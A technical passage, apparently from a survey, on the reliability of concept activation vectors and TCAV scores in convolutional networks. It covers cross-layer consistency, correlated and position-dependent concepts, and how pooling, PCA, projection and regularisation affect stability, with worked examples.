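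Preprocessing can also change the constants. In the same income network, Wenkmann and Garreau fitted CAVs to raw activations and to activations rescaled in two ways. The variance fell with more references in all three cases, but its size differed, and dividing by the largest absolute value made the sensitivities noticeably more variable. Changing the random seed for the fitting procedure had almost no effect. Researchers comparing layers therefore have to normalize them all in the same way before they can attribute a difference to width.

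### The same concept in different layers

Even perfect CAVs could give different answers in different layers. Nicolson and colleagues asked whether a vector in one layer can have exactly the same effect on the network as a vector in a later layer. Let *f* be the part of the network between the two layers. The vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

for the activations *a* of every possible input.

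This requirement is hard to meet even for a single rectifier. Suppose $v_1$ adds 1 to an activation. The rectifier's output rises from 2 to 3 if the activation was 2, but stays at 0 if it was −3, so no single $v_2$ can match both cases. In general, Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistent vectors exist only if *f* is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly with every step of $v_1$. They consider this unlikely in a trained network.

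To check this, they took a "striped" CAV from one layer of ResNet-50, added it to the activations, and let the network compute the result in the next layer. Then they added a vector directly in that next layer and measured the distance between the two outcomes. They compared several choices for the second vector:

- an ordinary "striped" CAV from the later layer
- a vector that gradient descent had optimized to make the distance as small as possible
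- the first CAV passed through *f*
- a CAV fitted to random images
- a completely random direction

The ordinary CAV came closer than the CAVs fitted to random images, so the two layers share some information about stripes. The optimized vector came closer still, but some error remained. Several optimization runs ended at nearly the same error, which suggests that no better vector exists. The optimized vector does not depend on a small set of labelled examples in the later layer, so the remaining error does not come from sampling, and more examples would not remove it.

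The definition is stricter than concept scores require, because it demands the same effect on every activation. The chain rule gives a more direct comparison. If $J(a)$ is the matrix of derivatives of *f* at *a*, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the class output at the two layers, then

$$g_1 \cdot v_1 = g_2 \cdot J(a)\,v_1$$

So a fixed direction $v_1$ in the first layer corresponds to a direction $J(a)\,v_1$ in the second that changes from image to image. The two layers give an image the same sensitivity only if $g_2$ is perpendicular to the difference between $J(a)\,v_1$ and $v_2$. This is not guaranteed, but it may happen for most images of a class even when the vectors are not consistent.

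Concept scores from different layers of the same network can contradict each other. Nicolson and colleagues built a dataset called Elements, whose images contain four simple shapes with different colours and textures, and trained a network with six convolutional layers on it. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence when measured in the fourth layer and a negative one in the fifth. The CAVs for shapes classified new images with more than 93 per cent accuracy in every layer tested. The fourth and fifth layers should have about the same dimension, because both have 128 channels and the network shrinks the grid of positions only in its first three layers.

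Similarly, in the second-to-last block of ResNet-50, "striped" raised the output for "tiger" and "leopard", but in earlier layers it appeared to have no effect. The second-to-last block has the same dimension as the block just before it.

To see how common such disagreement is, they counted how many layers gave TCAV scores on the same side of the average score for random CAVs. Their consistency score is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ResNet-50, but 23 per cent of the Elements scores and 14 per cent of the ResNet-50 scores were 0.5 or lower. The ResNet-50 results cover the 96 combinations of concept and class that they could usefully test in the last eight blocks, which are all in stages 3 and 4. These results show that choosing a deep layer does not remove disagreement, but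 not whether disagreement is worse in shallow layers.

Their likely explanation is that CAVs with the same label capture different parts of a concept. They generated images that strongly activate the "car" CAV of each layer. The images for the earlier of these layers contained box-like shapes, and those for the later ones contained recognizable pieces of cars. If a shallow "car" CAV represents boxes, a small or unstable score for the class "taxi" may correctly reflect how sensitive that class is to boxes, not to cars.

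### Correlated concepts

A CAV can also pick up a second concept that tends to appear with the first. If 80 per cent of the concept examples and 10 per cent of the reference examples also show this second concept, and the effects of the two on the activations simply add up, the difference of means is

$$\mu_C - \mu_R = \delta_{\text{first}} + 0.7\,\delta_{\text{second}}$$

The CAV approaches this value as the number of examples grows, so the error would remain even in a layer with ten dimensions and a million examples.

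Nicolson and colleagues deliberately produced such a case. In one version of Elements, colours and shapes were independent. In another, triangles could have any colour but only triangles could be red. They scored concepts for the class "striped triangles" in both versions. In the first, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in several layers. In the second, "red" did too. The network recognized all 2,374 test images with a striped triangle, including those with other colours, so it probably did not need red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had become similar, so "red" scored highly because "triangle" was important.

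In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested the problem on photographs of skin lesions. They trained a network on images without the microscope artefact, a dark frame like the view through a lens. They then added the artefact to some test images, more often to those showing melanoma, so that its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94 across nine test sets. The network had never seen the artefact, so it could not have learned to rely on it. Two kinds of CAV nonetheless gave the artefact substantial importance in all nine sets. A linear probe, which measures how well a classifier can read a concept from a layer, gave it more importance as the correlation rose, up to 12 per cent of the total for all concepts.

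A second test used a network that had learned the microscope artefact as a shortcut, and added a timestamp that no network had seen in training. As the timestamp became more closely correlated with the artefact, the score from ordinary CAVs swung between 0.5 and 11 per cent from one test set to the next. These results come from the last two layers of the network, where the dimension is lowest, so high dimension is an unlikely cause of the swings, even though they resemble the instability it produces.

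Their own method, ICON, analyses all the concepts together. It combines the concepts and the class labels into a few components that account for variation in the layer, then assigns each component's share of the variance to the concepts that contribute most to it. Variation that two correlated concepts share goes to the stronger one. In the skin-lesion tests, ICON assigned less than 1 per cent of the variance to the unlearned artefacts.

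ICON also did better on simulated images with known causes. Rane and colleagues created up to 100 concepts, 85 of which had no effect on the network's internal activity, and compared how each method divided importance among the concepts with the true division. On a scale from 0 to 1, ICON's error in the second-to-last layer was 0.22, and the lowest error among seven other methods was 0.39. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that a linear probe gave to the irrelevant ones increased 8- to 12-fold, while the importance that ICON gave them hardly changed.

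This comparison somewhat favours ICON, because the researchers defined true importance as a share of the layer's variance, which is what ICON estimates. Concept sensitivity measures how the class output responds to a concept, and a concept can account for much of a layer's variance without affecting the output. The skin-lesion tests are stronger evidence against the CAVs, since an artefact absent from a network's training data should not count as a learned shortcut under either definition.

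### The position of the concept in the image

A flattened CAV has separate entries for each position, so if the stripes in the concept examples are mostly on the left, it will represent "stripes on the left."

Nicolson and colleagues measured this by the length of the CAV's component at each position. When they restricted the concept to one side of the example images, the components on that side were the longest. They also trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". The CAV for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score for this class, while the CAV for stripes on the right often scored no differently from a random CAV.

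A CAV can also emphasize some positions over others by chance. Ordinary "striped" CAVs fitted in a late block of ResNet-50 with different random references each emphasized different parts of the image, and only the average over many CAVs was even. High dimension may make this problem worse. Stage 4 of ResNet-50 has 49 positions and stage 2 has 784, so 50 or 100 examples leave much more room for accidental patterns in the shallower layer. Position is therefore partly a rival to the dimension hypothesis, because a biased set of examples gives a wrong direction at any dimension, and partly a mechanism behind it, because a larger grid makes chance differences between positions harder to average out.

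### Forcing the layers to agree

One way to address contradictory scores is to train the CAVs to be consistent across layers. *GCAV* (ICCV 2025) uses contrastive learning to pull together the representations of one concept from different layers and push apart those of different concepts. It then merges each concept's representations into a single global vector. The resulting TCAV scores vary less from layer to layer.

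Less variation is weak evidence that the scores are correct. Agreement between independent measurements is informative because they are unlikely to share the same error, but the measurements are no longer independent once the training procedure rewards agreement. If the example images associate "male" with suits, for instance, the vectors from every layer can be consistent and still represent suits instead of "male".

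Nicolson and colleagues found that TCAV scores can agree across layers without any such training and still be untrustworthy. They fitted CAVs for medical signs of melanoma in a ResNet-50 trained on skin lesions. For many signs, the scores were consistent across layers and matched what a doctor would expect. But when the reference images were random, the CAVs classified new images with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy, barely above chance. When the reference images were ones that lacked the sign, accuracy rose to 60 to 75 per cent, but CAVs for opposite signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often the most similar to each other. The researchers concluded that neither set of scores was meaningful.

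Disagreement between layers can also be informative. When Rane and colleagues traced the microscope artefact through the network that had never learned it, ICON detected the artefact in the early layers, which encode much of what is visible in the picture, but not in the later ones. In a network that used the artefact as a shortcut, it remained important up to the class output. A method that makes all layers produce the same result could hide this difference, which someone looking for shortcuts needs to see.

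A better test of enforced agreement would use networks for which the correct attributions are known, such as the two trained on BAM. Suppose a global vector gave "bedroom" a high score in the scene network and a low one in the object network, at a layer where ordinary CAVs don't show this difference. That would be evidence of a more accurate attribution. Lower variance between layers is weaker evidence, because it could occur even if both networks got the same wrong score.

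## Reducing the number of dimensions by pooling or projection

At the end of ResNet-50's first stage, a CAV has 802,816 entries, one for every channel at every position. Representing a concept such as "striped" hardly requires that much detail, because the stripes' position in the picture rarely matters. An analyst can therefore shrink the activations before fitting the classifier, for example by averaging each channel over all positions. This usually makes the CAV more repeatable, but makes it more accurate only if the discarded detail was mostly noise.

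### Pooled, position-only and full CAVs

Mikriukov and colleagues compare three sizes of CAV, which they call 3D, 1D and 2D:

| CAV | Preparation of the activations | Entries at stage 1 of ResNet-50 | Information that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (3D) | None | 802,816 | Channel and position |
| Pooled (1D) | Average each channel over all positions | 256 | Channel |
| Position-only (2D) | Average all channels at each position | 3,136 | Position |

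A pooled CAV treats stripes on the left and right of an image alike. *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (2023) uses pooled CAVs to compare layers of different networks because these CAVs ignore position and have fewer parameters. A position-only CAV might suit a concept that usually appears in the same part of an image, such as "sky".

### Carrying a reduced CAV back to the layer

Averaging is a linear operation, so we can write it as a matrix $R$ that turns the *d* activations $a$ into a shorter list $z = Ra$. Suppose a classifier fitted to the short lists gives the vector $w$. Its score for an image is

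$$w\cdot z = w\cdot(Ra) = (R^\top w)\cdot a$$

so $v = R^\top w$ is the direction in the full layer that gives every image the same score. For an image with gradient $g$, the concept sensitivity is

$$g\cdot v = g\cdot(R^\top w) = (Rg)\cdot w$$

An analyst can therefore reduce the gradient in the same way as the activations and take the dot product in the lower-dimensional space. This works for any linear reduction, not just averaging.

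If a layer has two channels and two positions, and the pooled CAV is (0.6, 0.8), the equivalent vector in the full layer is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4), with each channel's weight split between its two positions. If the gradient is (2, 0, −1, 0.5), the sensitivity is 0.6 + 0 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4. Averaging the gradient over positions first gives (1, −0.25), and the dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is again 0.4.

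The size of the score depends on how the analyst scales the vector. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) fitted a CAV for physically impossible events to activations averaged over the patches of a video, then added the whole CAV to every patch. In the small example, this gives the direction (0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8) and a sensitivity of 0.8. In a layer with *P* positions, adding the CAV everywhere gives *P* times the sensitivity computed from averaged gradients. Scaling the vector carried back to the full layer to length one gives √*P* times that sensitivity, and √*P* is 56 at the first stage of ResNet-50. The sign is the same in all three cases, but pooled and full sensitivities are comparable in size only if both vectors have the same length in the full layer.

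Some researchers keep each channel's largest activation instead of its average. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, treat the choice between maximum and average as a setting to tune, and presume that either reduces noise. But taking a maximum is not linear. The position of the largest activation varies between images, so no single direction in the full layer corresponds to the CAV.

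### When averaging over positions helps

The angle between a difference-of-means CAV and the true direction depends on the ratio of the squared shift to the total variance. We can calculate how averaging changes this ratio.

Suppose one channel has *P* positions, and the concept shifts the activation at position *i* by $\delta_i$ on average. Suppose also that every activation has variance σ² and that the activations at any two positions have correlation ρ.

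1. Without averaging, the squared shift is $\sum\delta_i^2$ and the total variance is $P\sigma^2$.
2. After averaging, the squared shift is $(\sum\delta_i)^2/P^2$ and the variance is $\sigma^2\,[1+(P-1)\rho]/P$.
3. Dividing the ratio after averaging by the ratio before gives the gain:

$$G = \frac{\left(\sum_i\delta_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\delta_i^2\;[1+(P-1)\rho]}$$

If the concept shifts *m* of the *P* positions by the same amount and leaves the others alone, this simplifies to

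$$G = \frac{m}{1+(P-1)\rho}$$

Averaging improves the ratio by a factor of *P* if the concept shifts every position and the noise is independent across positions. It leaves the ratio unchanged if the concept shifts only one fixed position and the noise is independent, or if the concept shifts every position and the noise is the same everywhere. If the concept shifts only one fixed position and the noise is the same everywhere, averaging makes the ratio *P* times worse.

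The table applies this to the second stage of ResNet-50, which has 512 channels and 784 positions. As in the earlier worked example, the true shift has length 4, each activation has variance 1, and each group has 100 examples. The cosine between the full CAV and the true shift is 0.04 in every row.

| Positions the concept shifts | Correlation of the noise | Gain | Cosine in the pooled space | Cosine after carrying the CAV back |
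|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 | 0 | 784 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| All 784 | 0.01 | 89 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| All 784 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| All 784 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A fixed quarter | 0 | 196 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| One fixed position | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes almost all of the gain. A darker photograph changes many positions at once, so real activations may well be correlated across the whole picture, and the full factor of 784 is unrealistic.

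The last column is lower in the bottom two rows because a pooled CAV must give every position the same weight. If the concept affects only a quarter of the positions, even a perfect pooled CAV has a cosine of 0.5 with the true shift, and more examples cannot remove this error. Averaging also erases a concept that raises a channel on the left and lowers it equally on the right.

Pooling works better for a concept whose position varies between examples than for one at a fixed position. If a dog appears in a different place in each concept example, the average shift in activations is small but roughly equal at every position.

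Pooling can also reduce sign errors, but only if the gradient varies from position to position. With a difference-of-means CAV, pooling has the same effect on the sensitivity as replacing the gradient at each position with its average over all positions. At the output of ResNet-50's last stage, the gradient is already the same at every position because the network averages over positions right after that stage, so pooling changes only the scale of the sensitivity. A pooled CAV may be much more repeatable there and still give each image the same sign as the full CAV.

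In a shallow layer, the gradient varies with position. If the concept shifts all positions equally, the varying part of the gradient adds noise from the CAV to the estimated sensitivity without contributing to the true sensitivity. If the part common to all positions makes up a quarter of the gradient's squared length and the noise is independent, pooling halves the standard deviation of the sensitivity. The chance of a wrong sign in the earlier example then falls from 8 per cent to 0.2 per cent. But if the concept always appears in the same place, pooling mixes the relevant part of the gradient with irrelevant parts.

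### Consistency in six networks

Mikriukov and colleagues tested the three sizes of CAV in three object detectors (YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD) and three classifiers (ResNet-50, SqueezeNet and EfficientNet-B0). For each concept, they used 80 examples to fit the CAV and 20 to test it. The classifiers' concepts were "stripes", "zigzags" and "dots". For the detectors, they pasted one to five image patches showing heads, torsos or legs onto a background of random noise.

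They fitted each CAV 15 times and multiplied two numbers to get its stability:

$$\text{stability} = \text{separability}\times\text{consistency}$$

Consistency is again the average cosine similarity between runs. Separability here is the average F1 score, which is high only if the CAV identifies most of the concept images with few false positives. The reference examples were images of the other concepts, not random photographs.

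The table shows the shallowest tested layer of the three detectors and ResNet-50.

| Network | Consistency, pooled | Consistency, full | Separability, pooled | Separability, full | Stability, pooled | Stability, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.977 | 0.346 | 0.749 | 0.576 | 0.732 | 0.199 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.965 | 0.271 | 0.528 | 0.536 | 0.509 | 0.145 |
| SSD | 0.972 | 0.244 | 0.666 | 0.556 | 0.647 | 0.136 |
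| ResNet-50 | 0.969 | 0.726 | 0.668 | 0.716 | 0.647 | 0.520 |

Pooling helped most in the detectors, where the angle between CAVs from two runs fell from around 70 degrees or more to about 15. In YOLOv5 and SSD, the pooled CAVs also recognised the concepts better. In Faster R-CNN they did not, so stability improved only through consistency. In ResNet-50, pooling somewhat reduced separability in every layer but still increased stability overall.

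Position-only CAVs had the lowest stability overall because they recognised the concepts poorly. In the deepest tested layer of ResNet-50, their consistency was 0.976, but their F1 score was only 0.42. Mikriukov and colleagues argue that this supports the view that networks encode concepts in combinations of channels.

Even without pooling, CAVs can point in much the same direction each time and still fail to identify the concept. In the shallowest tested layer of EfficientNet, the full CAVs had a consistency of 0.787, the highest of the six networks at that depth, but their F1 score was the lowest, at 0.370. Pooling raised it only to 0.377. Flipping a coin for each image would score 0.40 if the test set held equal numbers of the three concepts.

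#### What changed between the runs

Mikriukov and colleagues write that the 15 runs had different "initialization parameters", but do not say whether each run also redrew the 80 training examples. If the examples stayed the same, consistency across runs does not show how much the CAV depends on the choice of images.

Even if the examples were redrawn for each run, any two runs would have shared most of them, because two random sets of 80 from the same 100 images share 64 on average. For a difference-of-means CAV, that overlap alone produces an average cosine of about 0.8, even if the concept has no effect on the activations. A classifier that always found the best solution would probably behave similarly. The detectors' full CAVs had cosines between 0.24 and 0.35, so much of their disagreement probably came from randomness in the training algorithm.

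This is still related to dimension, because with 240 training images (80 per concept), far more directions can separate the concepts for a full CAV than for a pooled one. But the experiment did not test how far a pooled CAV would move if it were retrained on 100 new images of stripes, and its consistency would probably be lower than 0.977 in that case.

#### Comparing cosines between spaces of different size

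A cosine between pooled CAVs in 256 dimensions is comparable to one between CAVs in the full layer's 802,816 dimensions, in the sense that both describe directions in the full layer. Mapping two pooled CAVs back to the full layer repeats each vector at every position, which leaves the angle between them unchanged. Unrelated random directions also have an average cosine of zero in both spaces.

However, a smaller space can force runs to agree. In the extreme case, an analyst could average all 802,816 activations into a single number. The CAV would be either +1 or −1, and runs that agreed on the sign would have a perfect consistency of 1, even if the CAV were useless.

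Multiplying by separability only partly corrects for this. If that one-number CAV made coin-flip predictions and had an F1 score of 0.40, its stability would be 0.40, twice the 0.199 of YOLOv5's full CAV, which recognises the concepts better. It is therefore more informative to report consistency and separability separately, along with the F1 score from guessing.

#### Consistency and depth

The results by depth only partly support the idea that wide shallow layers are the problem. In the detectors, the consistency of full CAVs was lowest or nearly lowest in the shallowest layer and generally rose with depth, reaching 0.844 in the deepest tested layer of SSD. It did not rise in the classifiers. In ResNet-50, consistency fell from 0.726 in the shallowest tested layer to 0.648 in the deepest, even though the deepest has one-eighth as many outputs. It also fell in EfficientNet, from 0.787 to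 0.638, and stayed almost level in SqueezeNet.

One possible reason is that stripes and dots usually fill the picture, while pasted heads and legs cover only part of it and so have a weaker effect on any one position. The detectors also received larger images, which gave their shallow layers more positions. The experiment changed the networks, concepts and image sizes together, so it can't separate these explanations.

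The consistency of pooled CAVs in ResNet-50 fell with depth, from 0.969 to 0.869, as the number of channels rose from 256 to 2,048. This would be expected if the number of dimensions matters, although the layers also differ in other ways. Unpooled CAVs became less consistent with depth too, so pooling was no more useful in the shallowest layer, where it raised stability by 0.13, than in the deeper layers, where it raised it by 0.15 to 0.25.

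### Whether pooling makes attributions more stable

A more consistent CAV should give more consistent sensitivities, but Mikriukov and colleagues did not measure how much the sensitivities varied across the 15 runs. SmoothGrad's smaller effect on pooled attributions concerns errors in the gradient, not in the CAV.

*Visual-TCAV* provides the closest measurement. It started with 120 images of "striped" and 75 of "steeple", drew smaller random subsets 50 times, and recomputed the pooled CAV and the attribution. With 30 images, the attribution differed from the original by less than 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even five images gave a rough estimate. Adding 30 random photographs to 30 concept examples raised the attribution only slightly.

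These results are encouraging, but they come from the last layer of a ResNet, so they don't address instability in shallow layers. The subsets also came from the same images as the CAV they were compared with, which makes agreement more likely. Without a full-dimensional CAV for comparison, we can't tell how much of the stability came from pooling. No comparable measurement seems to exist for a shallow layer.

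*Visual-TCAV* also recovers the location information that pooling discards. It multiplies each channel of an image's activations by the matching entry in the pooled CAV, then sums the results to map where the concept appears. It uses this map to weight attributions computed separately at each position. The method sets negative entries of the CAV to zero and keeps only positive attributions, so it can't show that a concept counts against a class.

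Some analyses need information about location. For example, a pooled CAV could not have shown that the network Nicolson and colleagues studied responded differently to stripes on the left and on the right.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the activations vary most. To use it for a CAV, an analyst subtracts the average activations, keeps each image's coordinates along the first *k* directions, and fits the classifier to those coordinates. The rows of $R$ are these *k* directions, so $R^\top w$ again maps the classifier's weights back to the layer's activation space. Any part of the gradient outside the span of these directions does not affect the sensitivity.

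Alam used PCA because there were only 216 training videos for 768 dimensions, and the classifier could learn a direction that pointed the wrong way. Keeping 64 components raised the number of examples per dimension from 0.28 to 3.4. Alam also reversed any CAV whose accuracy on separate validation videos was below 50 per cent. The best layer reached 70 per cent accuracy, but Alam did not compare CAVs with and without PCA, so PCA's effect on their stability is unknown.

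How much PCA can help depends on where the concept lies. If $\delta_j$ is the true shift along component *j* and $\lambda_j$ is the variance along it, keeping *k* components changes the ratio of squared shift to total variance to

$$s_k = \frac{\sum_{j\le k}\delta_j^2}{\sum_{j\le k}\lambda_j}$$

In the layer described earlier, 100 directions have variance 1,000 and the other 399,900 have variance 1. Keeping the first 100 principal components reduces the number of dimensions by a factor of 4,000 but removes only 80 per cent of the variance. The ratio improves fivefold if the whole shift lies within those 100 directions, but if the shift lies entirely in the others, PCA removes the concept and leaves only noise.

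*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) likewise objects that PCA misses concepts that do not influence the variance. One alternative is supervised PCA. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) notes that this method distinguishes directions that vary a lot from directions that predict something.

PCA keeps the noisiest directions, so it may not make the sign of the sensitivity much more reliable even when it improves the angle. In the example, if the gradient lies among the first 100 directions, the chance of a wrong sign remains 48 per cent.

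The choice of images used to compute the components also matters. With 200 examples, PCA can find at most 199 directions in which they vary. A support vector machine's vector effectively already lies in the space they span, so keeping all of them changes nothing. Keeping fewer changes the CAV, but the components still differ with each new set of examples. It would be better to compute the components once from thousands of unlabelled photographs and reuse them in every run. This would probably make CAVs more consistent, but as with pooling, the agreement would partly reflect the fixed choice of components.

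Martin (2019), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, used PCA only to plot activations in two dimensions. In Inception v3, a convolutional network, several concepts formed fairly clear clusters near the output but overlapped more in the shallowest tested layer, which has 313,600 outputs. The concepts may still be separable along other components, so this overlap does not show that a CAV would fail in that layer.

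#### Using a component as the concept direction

Some researchers skip the classifier and use a principal component as the concept direction. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) pairs examples with and without the concept, subtracts the activations within each pair, flips the sign of each difference at random, and takes the top component. This works if the concept accounts for most of the difference within a pair. If brightness varies more than the concept does, the top component may represent brightness.

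*Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) gives a bound for a related method, which takes the top component of activations from inputs chosen to show one concept. With *n* inputs and an angle θ between the estimated and the true direction,

$$\sin\theta \le O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}}\right)$$

with high probability. Going from 100 to 400,000 dimensions increases this bound by only about 70 per cent, which makes the curse of dimensionality look almost harmless. However, the theorem assumes that the noise is bounded and that the concept stands out clearly from it. In the earlier worked example, every extra dimension adds noise, so the length of the noise grows without limit and a bound with a fixed constant does not apply.

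### Random projection

A random projection multiplies the activations by a matrix of random numbers, for example to reduce 400,000 activations to 2,000. This saves memory and approximately preserves the distances between images, so a classifier can still separate groups that are far apart. But it does not reduce the error in the CAV, because on average it shrinks the true shift and the noise by the same proportion.

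It can even make the signs worse. If the entries of $R$ have mean zero and variance 1/*k*, the sensitivity after projection equals the original one on average, but with an extra random error whose variance is about

$$\frac{\|g\|^2\,\|\hat w\|^2}{k}$$

where $\hat w$ is the unscaled difference-of-means CAV. In the 400,000-dimensional example, the gradient has length 1 and the CAV has length 89.5, so projecting to 2,000 dimensions adds an error with a standard deviation of 2. The average sensitivity is only 0.2. The chance of a wrong sign rises from 8 to 46 per cent.

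Using the same random matrix in every run would hide this problem, because each run would contain much the same error. No one appears to have published measurements of how random projection affects the stability of CAVs or attributions.

### Matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) describes the activations at each position as a non-negative weighted sum of a few recurring patterns. Each pattern has one entry per channel, so it is the same size as a pooled CAV. The weights show how strongly each pattern appears at each position.

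Unlike pooling, a factorisation in which each position supplies its own list of channel activations keeps the location. *Concept-Based Techniques for "Musicologist-friendly" Explanations in a Deep Music Classifier* (2022) uses a factorisation of this general kind and projects the resulting concepts back onto the notes of a piece. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) averages the weights over positions after factorising, which leaves one number per concept but discards the location.

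Treating every position as a separate example gives 784 examples per image at the second stage of ResNet-50. These examples are far from independent, because neighbouring positions are similar.

The main drawback of factorisation is that the analyst can't choose the concepts in advance. Mikriukov and colleagues, who used NMF to find the body parts for their detector experiment, inspected 30 patterns and kept three. Some concepts had appeared in more than one layer. An analyst who wants to test "striped" may find no matching pattern, or one that mixes stripes with something else. The factorisation also discards whatever the chosen number of patterns can't reproduce, including any part of the gradient that lies outside them. None of these studies measures whether the patterns, or attributions based on them, stay the same when the images change.

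### Selecting channels

Instead of combining activations, an analyst can keep some channels and drop the rest. Fan and Fan proposed doing this with genes in tumour data, keeping only those whose averages differ most between the groups relative to their spread. Selecting channels this way works well if the concept affects a few of them strongly, but it discards most of the signal if the concept shifts many channels a little. The score also omits any influence the concept has on the class output through the dropped channels.

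Delzer and Bender describe a related technique that traces a prediction back through only selected channels, on the assumption that channels in deeper layers represent recognisable concepts. This assumption is weakest in shallow layers, where a channel may respond to any edge at a certain angle.

Selection can itself be unstable. Suppose an analyst ranks 400,000 activations by how much their averages differ between the two groups, measured in standard errors. Even if the concept affects none of them, the largest difference will be about five standard errors. The top activations would seem related to the concept but would change in the next run. Choosing among 512 pooled channels reduces this risk, as does choosing them with different examples from those used to fit the CAV. No one seems to have measured how channel selection affects the consistency of CAVs in shallow layers.

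### Compressing the CAV after fitting

*GCAV* (2025) reduces the number of dimensions of the CAVs instead of the activations. For each layer, it trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to turn the layer's CAVs into short vectors of one fixed length. This makes CAVs from layers of different widths easier to combine and saves computation. However, the classifier fits each CAV in the full layer before the autoencoder compresses it, so the CAV already contains the error caused by having few examples. The autoencoder may smooth out differences between CAVs, but it has no additional concept images with which to correct an error they share.

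## Regularisation, mean differences and more examples

An analyst can change how the classifier is fitted, or add examples, instead of reducing the number of dimensions. The usual first step is to penalise large weights, which is called regularisation.

### What a penalty does to the direction

A penalised classifier minimises the sum of its errors on the examples and a penalty that grows with the size of its weights. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength.

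| Penalty | Added term | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | $\lambda\sum_j w_j^2$ | Shrinks them, but rarely to exactly zero |
| Lasso | $\lambda\sum_j \lvert w_j\rvert$ | Sets many of them to exactly zero |
| Elastic net | Both terms | Sets many to zero, but tends to keep correlated activations together |

Shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change a CAV, because the CAV is scaled to length one. For example, the weights (0.3, 0.4) and (0.03, 0.04) both become (0.6, 0.8). A penalty can therefore help only by changing the vector's direction.

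Ridge regression shows when this happens. Let $s_j$ be the variance of the examples along their *j*-th principal component, and $c_j$ the covariance between that component and the label (+1 for concept, −1 for reference). The fitted weight is

$$w_j = \frac{c_j}{s_j+\lambda}$$

The penalty turns the vector towards the directions in which the examples vary most. Suppose two components have variances of 100 and 1, and their covariances with the label are 3 and 0.5. Without a penalty, the weights are (0.03, 0.5), and the vector is 87 degrees from the first component. The angle falls to 18 degrees with λ = 100 and to 9 degrees with a very large λ. If the variance were the same along every component, the penalty would divide all the weights by the same number and the direction wouldn't change.

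Lasso can turn the concept vector much further, because it sets most weights to zero. It generally keeps no more non-zero weights than there are examples, so 200 examples give at most 200 out of 802,816 at the first stage of ResNet-50. This works well for a concept that affects only a handful of activations. But if the concept shifts 20,000 activations equally, a vector with 200 non-zero weights cannot have a cosine above √(200/20,000) = 0.1 with the true shift. Elastic net can keep more non-zero weights than there are examples.

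### From the maximum margin to the difference of means

Logistic regression with a ridge penalty links two familiar kinds of CAV. It minimises

$$\sum_i \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

where $y_i$ is +1 or −1. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives

$$\lambda w=\sum_i y_i\,p_i\,x_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the fitted classifier gives to the wrong label for example *i*. The CAV is thus a weighted sum of the examples, and the worst-classified examples count most.

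If the penalty is very strong, *w* is close to zero and the classifier can hardly tell the examples apart. With *n* examples in each group, every $p_i$ is then about one half, so

$$\lambda w \approx \frac{n}{2}\,(\bar x_C-\bar x_R)$$

This is the direction of the difference of means. Groups of unequal size give the same direction, as long as the penalty doesn't apply to the offset *b*. A strongly penalised support vector machine also gives this direction when the groups are the same size, because every example lies inside the margin and counts equally.

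If the penalty is very weak and a flat boundary can separate the examples, *w* grows longer and longer. Each $p_i$ then falls roughly as $e^{-\|w\| r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the distance from example *i* to the boundary. When $\|w\| = 20$, an example at distance 1 counts about 22,000 times as much as one at distance 1.5. Only the nearest examples matter, so the loss is lowest at the boundary that makes the smallest distance as large as possible. This maximum-margin boundary is the one that a support vector machine that tolerates no errors would find.

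In a wide layer, these two extremes can be almost the same vector. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the noise vectors of any two examples are nearly perpendicular and about the same length. All the examples then lie at about the same distance from the boundary and get about the same weight. In the earlier worked example with 100 examples per group, the maximum-margin CAV and the difference of means are about 8 degrees apart at 10,000 dimensions and about 1 degree apart at 400,000. Both are 74 degrees from the true shift at 10,000 dimensions and 87 degrees at 400,000, so no choice of λ makes much difference.

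A ridge-penalised CAV is always a weighted sum of the examples, which also limits how closely it can align with the true shift. At 10,000 dimensions, the best possible weighted sum has a cosine of about 0.30 with the true shift, and finding it would require knowing that shift. The difference of means has a cosine of 0.27.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a penalty can turn a real CAV more than this, though not necessarily towards the concept.

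### Measured effects of penalties

Schrouff and colleagues compared ridge, lasso and elastic net, choosing the regularisation strength by cross-validation, which tests each value on examples left out of the fitting. Elastic net classified held-out examples best and produced sparse CAVs, but none of the schemes they tried increased the size of the ICS scores.

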